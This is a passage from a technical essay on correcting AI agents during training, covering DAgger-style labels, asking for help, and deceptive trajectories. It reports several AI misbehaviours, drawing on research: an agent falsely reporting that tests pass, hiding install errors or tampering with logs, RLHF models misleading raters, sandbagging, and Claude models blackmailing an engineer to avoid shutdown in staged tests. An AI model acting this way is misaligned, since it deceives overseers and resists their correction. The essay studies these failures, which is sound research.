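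Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic found the tip in its test logs 72 days later, on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

| Time | Best label | What it could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the submission | don't submit the form | prevent the false tip |
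| Right after it | tell the police that the tip is false | stop anyone from acting on it |
| September 28, from the logs | either of the above, as training data | the behaviour of later models |

Neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip before September 28, so nobody supplied either of the first two labels in time. The case came from an evaluation, but a DAgger rollout on the live web would carry the same risk.

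The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic judged that this and the other cases it had found did little real-world harm. A false tip is also easier to withdraw than a deletion is to undo, at least on the same night. But μ applies only if the expert takes over immediately. If nobody notices for 72 days, a mistake that was easy to correct can become hard to correct, and the harm can exceed μ.

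### Simulation, vetoes and value labels

The simplest way to avoid damage in training is to let the student work on a copy of the database. If the student deletes the copy, the expert labels the state before the command, and the developers restore the copy. This makes training safe but doesn't lower μ in real use. The deletion therefore has to count as a total loss in the training signal, even though restoring the copy takes seconds.

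Copies work well for files and code, but less well for people. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who emails potential clients. Nobody can restart a real client relationship, and a simulation won't anticipate everything that clients might need.

An expert or a monitoring program can also check each action before it runs and veto harmful ones. This produces the useful label while it can still prevent the damage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic version, a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not have stopped the police tip, because the test allowed the model to visit that website.

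If a veto catches 95% of deletions in the 50-turn example, the failure rate falls from 39% to 2.5%. Without the veto, the student still fails 39% of the time unless it has also trained on the blocked actions. It helps if the expert supplies a replacement action instead of ending the task, because the rollout can then continue and reach later states that also need labels.

Value labels give rare disasters more weight in training than action labels do. In the example with five disagreements per run, deletions are 0.2% of the disagreements, so they contribute 0.2% of a loss that counts action labels. But they account for 17% of the total cost, so they contribute 17% of a loss based on values.

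AggreVaTe measures the value of an action by taking it and letting the expert finish the task. On a live server, it would have to delete the database to measure the harm of deleting it. Value labels for irreversible actions should therefore come from a simulation or from the expert's own estimate. A rough estimate is often enough, since an administrator knows without trying it that deleting a database would be a disaster.

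### How often must a cautious learner ask for help?

Checking every action takes a lot of the expert's time, so ideally the learner would ask only when it was unsure. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how many questions this requires. They argue that training in a controlled lab isn't enough, because a sufficiently general agent will eventually face situations that the lab didn't include.

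In their model, an agent goes through T steps without resets. At each step it either acts alone or asks a mentor and takes the mentor's action. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of getting through all T steps is the product of these probabilities for the actions it takes. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

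Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, meaning that what the agent learns in one situation also helps in similar ones. Specifically, they assume that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

The first theorem shows that, even with local generalization, if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps has a worst-case regret that approaches 1. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

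Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and on average one in 40,000 wrong actions causes a catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and guesses wrong half the time in those, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would always avoid it.

The positive theorem also assumes that the agent is given a class of policies that includes the mentor's policy, and that this class is simple enough to learn online. For some classes, the theorem also requires that the situations aren't too concentrated in a few places.

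The algorithm keeps a weight on each candidate policy and occasionally queries the mentor at random to update the weights. Before taking a proposed action, it finds the nearest earlier situation in which it queried the mentor and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too far from the current one, it queries the mentor again. The weights limit the number of mistakes and the distance check limits the risk of each one, so the total risk can stay small even though a catastrophe means total loss.

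Regret then shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the formulas give these values for a million steps.

| Dimensions | Questions | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 966,000 | 0.93 |

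The theorem is therefore of little practical use unless a few dimensions capture everything that affects safety.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward and whose actions affect later states. It illustrates the difficulty with the Heaven or Hell problem, in which one first action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent can't tell which is which without help.

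The example also shows why low regret in DAgger's sense doesn't rule out a disaster. DAgger's regret compares policies on the states the learner visited. Once the learner is in Hell, every action is equally bad, so it has no further regret. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and follows their own path, so an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1. (DAgger's final bound also compares separate paths, but it accounts for the difference only through μ.)

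With this stricter comparison, both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to constants and logarithms. For a million steps, that is about 32,000 questions with one dimension and 534,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this growth is almost linear in T when n is large, and that the algorithm must measure distances between states perfectly. The agent starts with no data, and they expect that initial demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of questions.

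### Deferring when plausible experts disagree

The learner in Cohen and colleagues' method considers several models of the expert and queries the expert when their predictions differ, so it doesn't need a measure of distance.

1. Give each candidate model of the expert a weight, and update the weights after every answer from the expert.
2. Rank the candidates by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those above it.
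3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept candidates gives it.
4. Take each action with that lowest probability, and use whatever probability remains to ask the expert.

Suppose the learner keeps two plausible models of the expert. One gives "edit" 60%, "test" 40% and "delete" 0%, and the other gives them 55%, 40% and 5%. The learner takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it edits 55% of the time, tests 40% of the time and asks the expert the remaining 5%. It never deletes anything on its own, because one model gives that action 0%.

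If the true model has initial weight w, the learner keeps it at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as the learner keeps the true model, it takes an action on its own only if the expert might take that action in the same situation.

The guarantee on questions is much weaker. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of actions, then

E Σ_t θ_t³ ≤ |A| (24/w + 12) / α³

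The sum is finite even over an infinite run, so queries become rarer over time. But with ten actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the right-hand side is about 2.4 × 10^13. Even a learner that queried at every step would satisfy the bound for the first 24 trillion steps. The chance of losing the true model could still be as high as 10%, and cutting α tenfold to lower it would make the bound a thousand times larger.

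Another theorem covers events that the expert would cause only rarely. With the same numbers and a run of 1,000 steps, its bound falls below 1 only if the event's probability under the expert is less than about 10^(−1,250,000). The theorem also requires that the environment and the expert respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it.

The method did much better in a small simulation where the learner recommended restaurants to three clients. A client who saw clear evidence of the wrong tastes would leave for good. The learner started with about half a million candidate models and asked an average of 487 questions in 32,768 steps. About three eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, and the learner asked on about 4% of those. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

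In the simulation, the candidates included the exact expert, as the theorems require. A language model probably can't represent a human expert exactly, and Cohen and colleagues leave open the case where the candidates only approximate the expert. Choosing α is also hard because a good choice depends on w, which the developers don't know.

Both methods depend on recognising which situations are unfamiliar or disputed. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, the spots will wrongly look similar in a representation that records only size. Similarly, a police tip form has much the same boxes as a shop's contact form, so a learner that had safely filled in thousands of contact forms might submit the police form without asking.

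## Is there a correction label for a deceptive trajectory?

Claude's false police tip didn't mislead its overseers. The test logs contained the text Claude submitted, so anyone who read them could work out what it should have done instead. This is harder to work out when the rollout misleads the labeller.

A deceptive trajectory is a rollout that leads its overseer to believe something false that the model's own information contradicts. For example, a coding agent's trajectory is deceptive if the agent correctly reads that its tests failed and reports success anyway, but if it misread the results, the report is an honest mistake. The definition doesn't require a motive, and a literally true statement can still deceive. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an investment adviser that mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks.

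### Before and after the false statement

Suppose an agent runs its tests, three fail, and it reports "all tests pass". The best label depends on when the labeller steps in and what evidence is left.

| Moment | Best label | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the report | "three tests fail" | anyone who can read the test log |
| After the report, with the log at hand | "my report was wrong, three tests fail" | anyone who reads the log, or the agent |
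| After the report, with no log | unknown | at most the agent |

As with an irreversible action, only the earliest label prevents the harm. But admitting a deception can do more good than apologizing for a deleted database, because the overseer may not have acted on the false belief yet. If the overseer has already released the program, the admission comes too late to protect some of its users.

In the last row, the overseer has no evidence. The agent should still admit the failures if it remembers them, but nobody else can tell whether they happened. A labeller who demands an admission after every report would teach the agent to confess to failures that mostly never happened. It is better to mark the case as unknown and leave it out of the training data. Sometimes the labeller can recreate the evidence, here by running the tests again, but that wouldn't be possible for a false summary of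 an unrecorded phone call.

### The hidden-state argument

Let s be the full situation, including the test log, and let o(s) be the part the labeller sees. The label can depend only on o(s). If an honest report in s₁ and a false one in s₂ look the same to the labeller, so that o(s₁) = o(s₂), both get the same label.

In the Mario experiment, the expert saw more than the learner, but here the agent has seen more than the labeller, because only the agent has read the log.

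The DAgger theorem still holds when the labeller can't see the log, but it only guarantees performance relative to the labeller's own policy. That labeller would also have written "all tests pass", so the student can match the policy exactly, with zero regret, and still make all its false reports.

Suppose the agent reports "all tests pass" after every run and is wrong one time in ten. A labeller who sees only the reports can do no better than approve them all, which produces 100 wrong labels per 1,000 reports. Rejecting them all would produce 900 wrong labels, and approving a random 90% would produce 180. After ten rounds of 1,000 reports, 1,000 of the 10,000 labels are wrong. Unlike ordinary rater noise, these errors don't average out, because every run with failing tests gets the same wrong label.

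If the labeller can read the log, the 100 false reports get the label "tests fail". The agent sees the log too, so it can learn when to write each report.

Reading every log may be too expensive. If the labeller reads a random 10% of them, they will find about 10 of the 100 false reports and leave 900 labels unchecked. If the developer keeps the unchecked labels as approvals, the runs with failing tests will have 90 labels of "all tests pass" and 10 of "tests fail", so a student that fits the data will still make the false report about 90% of the time. If the developer discards the unchecked labels, only 100 remain, but all of them are correct and 10 are corrections, so the small checked set is much better here than the large mixed one.

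Access to the log helps only if the agent can't tamper with it. An agent that can edit the tests or suppress error messages can make the log as misleading as the report.

### What do raters reward when they can't see the log?

Training on ratings can make an agent less honest. Suppose a true report of success is worth 1 to the user, a false one −1, and a report of failure 0. Tests fail in 10% of runs. The raters know this rate but can't see the log, so they score every report of success at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

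| Agent | Average true value | Average score from raters |
|---|---|---|
| Reports truthfully | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Always reports success | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The honest agent is better by 0.10 but scores 0.08 lower, even though the raters' average score for the other agent is exactly right. It scores lower because it gets 0 for every failure it admits and no extra credit for the reliability of its other reports. If the raters come to trust it and score its reports of success at 1, a false report raises its score even more than before.

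*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops the general theory. By its definition, a policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if raters score it higher and overrate its rollouts by more on average. The agent that always reports success meets both conditions relative to the honest agent, since its score is 0.80 instead of 0.72 and raters overrate its rollouts by an average of 0.18 instead of 0.

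They also define overjustification, in which a policy gives up true value to keep raters from underrating it. For example, an agent might fill its log with details the user doesn't want, because raters could take a short log as a sign that the agent had skipped the work.

Their main theorem assumes that the situation fully determines what raters see, and that raters judge consistently by their expectations and supply unlimited comparisons. Under these assumptions, if training reaches a policy that is optimal by the raters' scores but not in truth, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with any truly optimal policy that doesn't get the top score. The problem therefore isn't due to carelessness or a lack of data.

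Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that installs software and can silence error messages. When a rater sees no message about a package, the agent may have skipped it, or it may have tried to install it, failed and hidden the error. If the rater considers hiding unlikely enough, the agent learns to hide errors. In a small simulation, the agent switched between hiding errors and installing openly exactly where the theory predicted.

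A developer who knew exactly what raters believe could sometimes correct for those beliefs. But in the installation example, a successful installation looks the same to raters whether or not the agent had silenced errors, so their comparisons determine only the average value of the two cases. If raters consider the cases equally likely and the average is 3, the values could be 3 and 3, or 1 and 5. More comparisons can't distinguish between these pairs, and training on a reward model with the wrong pair may lead the agent to silence errors. In four simulated settings, a learner that knew the raters' beliefs found the best policy three times, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck.

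Raters who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly could work out its average value correctly without looking at any rollouts, so they would have little need to rate them. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

### Do models trained on approval mislead people?

The best-known experiment on this is also the most disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong output as correct.

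| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preference model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs hardly became more accurate, yet people approved of them more often. On the question-answering task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Many of the wrong programs passed every test the human judges wrote.

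*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, from ICLR Blogposts, reports serious flaws in the training setup. The reward models never received the passage, and the student received only a shortened version. In about 86–88% of the examples, that version didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The student learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

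The critics repeated the training with the general preference model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer student and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the full passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell while the reward rose, so missing information alone doesn't explain the original decline. They didn't rerun the human study or the other two settings, though they found that roughly 30% of the programming problems had also been cut short.

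Given this critique, the 2024 figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading models. The two studies together still support the hidden-state argument. A reward model without the passage can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and restoring the passage gave the trained model an incentive to be accurate. The human judges had the passage but only three minutes, and reading its roughly 5,000 tokens would take perhaps 15 minutes.

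*Machine Bullshit* uses a shopping task designed so that the assistant sees a table of product features and the customer sees only prices. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the approval of simulated customers, then recorded what the model claimed about a feature the customer had asked for.

| What the assistant's table shows | Claims the feature, before training | Claims the feature, after training |
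|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Only the last row meets the definition of a deceptive trajectory. The case where the table contains no information doesn't qualify, because nothing there contradicts the assistant's claim. The three cases were equally common in the test, so the table supported 73% of the assistant's positive claims before training and only 39% afterwards.

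Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model believed from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers about the feature. They concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts but had mostly not become confused about them. This is fairly direct evidence that training on uninformed approval can produce deceptive trajectories. However, the model was small, another language model played the customers, and the customers could not check anything before approving, whereas real raters often have some way to check.

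### Showing raters the outcome

If missing information causes the problem, developers could supply it before asking for a rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests this in the same shopping environment. After the conversation, the simulated customer decides whether to buy, another model simulates what happens next, and the customer then rates the assistant. A customer who needed an 8K television but bought a 4K one discovers the mistake before rating the assistant.

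The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two assistants. Both had learned from simulated customers, one from immediate ratings and the other from ratings given after the outcome. Ratings are out of 5. Utility is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and at most 1 for a suitable purchase.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
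|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row illustrates the hidden-state argument. Real people gave the two assistants nearly the same rating at the end of the conversation, although one left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Once the raters saw the outcome, they could easily tell the difference.

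The method works well here because the outcome is simple and the simulation contains the product's true features. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes can even come from the AI's own model of the world, as long as what the AI told the user doesn't affect those outcomes. But the simulation has to contain the relevant fact. In the example of the test reports, someone has to add the log, or the bug it would have revealed. A simulation based only on the fact that 90% of runs pass would give a report of success an average value of 0.8, so false reports would still be rewarded.

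### Rewarding the model for admitting it

When nobody else has the information, a developer can try to get it from the model. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a four-step method for doing this.

1. The model answers a request and receives the usual reward for its answer.
2. A further message asks for a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them and notes any uncertainties.
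3. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone.
4. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting that it cheated.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and ran it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 22% if the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, and about 7% if it misbehaved in 60%.

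The judge who scores the confession can make mistakes too, so it isn't obvious why the model wouldn't lie to this judge as well. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, answer that telling the truth is usually the easier way to earn the reward. In their reasoning, honesty pays if

chance that the judge accepts a true admission > chance that the judge believes a false denial

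Suppose a false denial would succeed half the time. A true admission might succeed 95% of the time, because the agent with three failing tests can quote the relevant lines of the log, which a judge can check in seconds. The admission reveals the hidden information, so the judge can tell an honest confession from a dishonest one.

The inequality reverses if a false denial would succeed more often than an admission, say 99% of the time rather than 95%. This is most likely when no evidence is left, or when the admission concerns something hard to demonstrate. Confession training should therefore work best after a false statement when the evidence is still available, and worst where the labeller would have had to write "unknown".

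An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports the favourable case. The model had to write sentences with a required number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to cheat by writing the required number after a sentence, for instance "(12)" after a sentence of 11 words. As training continued, the judge caught fewer of the wrong answers. The same weak judge also scored the confessions, yet by the end the model confessed to nearly all of its failures. This is encouraging, but anyone could have detected these failures by counting the words.

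Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. After this training, a model that had misbehaved was much more likely to state clearly that it had failed an instruction, mainly because it less often said it was unsure. On a test for sandbagging, where a model gives wrong answers on purpose, confessions seemed to get worse. In most of the missed cases, which the researchers consider borderline, the model admitted that it gave wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a score that would have stopped its deployment. That result fits the inequality, because a judge can check an answer much more easily than the reason for giving it.

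OpenAI reports that almost all missed confessions came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. This is good news about the model, but it means the tests show little about how the method affects a model that is trying to hide something.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, come closer to that case. They trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. This training carried over to a sabotage task, where the models were more likely to reveal a hidden objective when questioned, even if they had been instructed to conceal it.

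Confessions still don't supply the most valuable label, the one for the moment before the false report. OpenAI acknowledges that they reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. A developer could use an admission to find the false report, correct it and train the agent on the correction. But if the correction makes the original answer less rewarding, the agent is penalized for admitting the truth, and the method depends on admissions carrying no penalty. It is safer to use the admission to fix whatever rewarded the false report, such as a grader that never checks the log.

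### Behaviour that doesn't occur in training

Even a labeller who sees everything can label only what the student does during training. Suppose an agent has learned to report test results honestly in every training environment, but 2% of its customers' tasks use a build system that never appeared in training, and on those tasks it reports success even when tests fail. If tests fail in 10% of those runs, one in 500 customer tasks ends with a false report, yet even a million more training rollouts would contain no false reports for the labeller to correct.

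DAgger's guarantee covers the distribution shift that a student causes through its own actions, but it assumes that tasks come from the same distribution in training and in use. It therefore doesn't cover a student that behaves differently on tasks unlike those in training. Two students that behave identically in training have the same disagreement rate and the same regret in every round, whatever they would do elsewhere. This gap exists even if the student can't recognise that it is being tested, but a student that can recognise a test could be honest wherever there are labels and dishonest everywhere else.

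*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap of this kind at Anthropic. Nearly all the training meant to make the Claude 4 models behave well consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. In staged tests where the models acted as agents, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the training had not covered such situations and that the models fell back on what they had learned earlier, including from fiction about AI.

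They then tried several kinds of additional training data on Claude Sonnet 4. In the tests, the model could reach its goal unethically. The score is the average of its rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Amount | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
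| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two rows have equally good test results. But training directly on cases like the test did not improve results in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall score in those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. It had trained on staged dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

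Kutasov and colleagues warn that direct training of this kind makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much. Once a developer has trained a model on a type of test, a good score on that test is weak evidence of how the model behaves in other situations.

The experiments aren't a test of DAgger, since most of them used offline fine-tuning and no expert corrected the student at each step. They also concern blackmail and sabotage more than false reports. The advice data did well partly because the researchers prepared it carefully. In the last step, Claude rewrote each response to follow Anthropic's written principles more closely, and without that step the misbehaviour rate in the tests was 19%. So training data that differs from the test isn't enough by itself to produce behaviour that carries over.

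Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show more directly that the labels don't determine behaviour elsewhere. They trained models on documents about different statements of how a model should behave, then gave them all the same alignment fine-tuning. The models adopted different values depending on the documents.

Good behaviour can also generalise to situations that no labeller has seen, although the no-regret argument gives no reason to expect it. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of this material was designed around the blackmail test, but the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

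Confession training may narrow the gap in a different way. Its judge doesn't need to know in advance whether the model broke a rule, so Barak and colleagues propose using confession training in every reinforcement learning environment, not only in special honesty tests. The model would then be less likely to learn to be honest only when a situation looks like a test. They acknowledge that a model may confess honestly when asked and still leave out what nobody thought to ask about.
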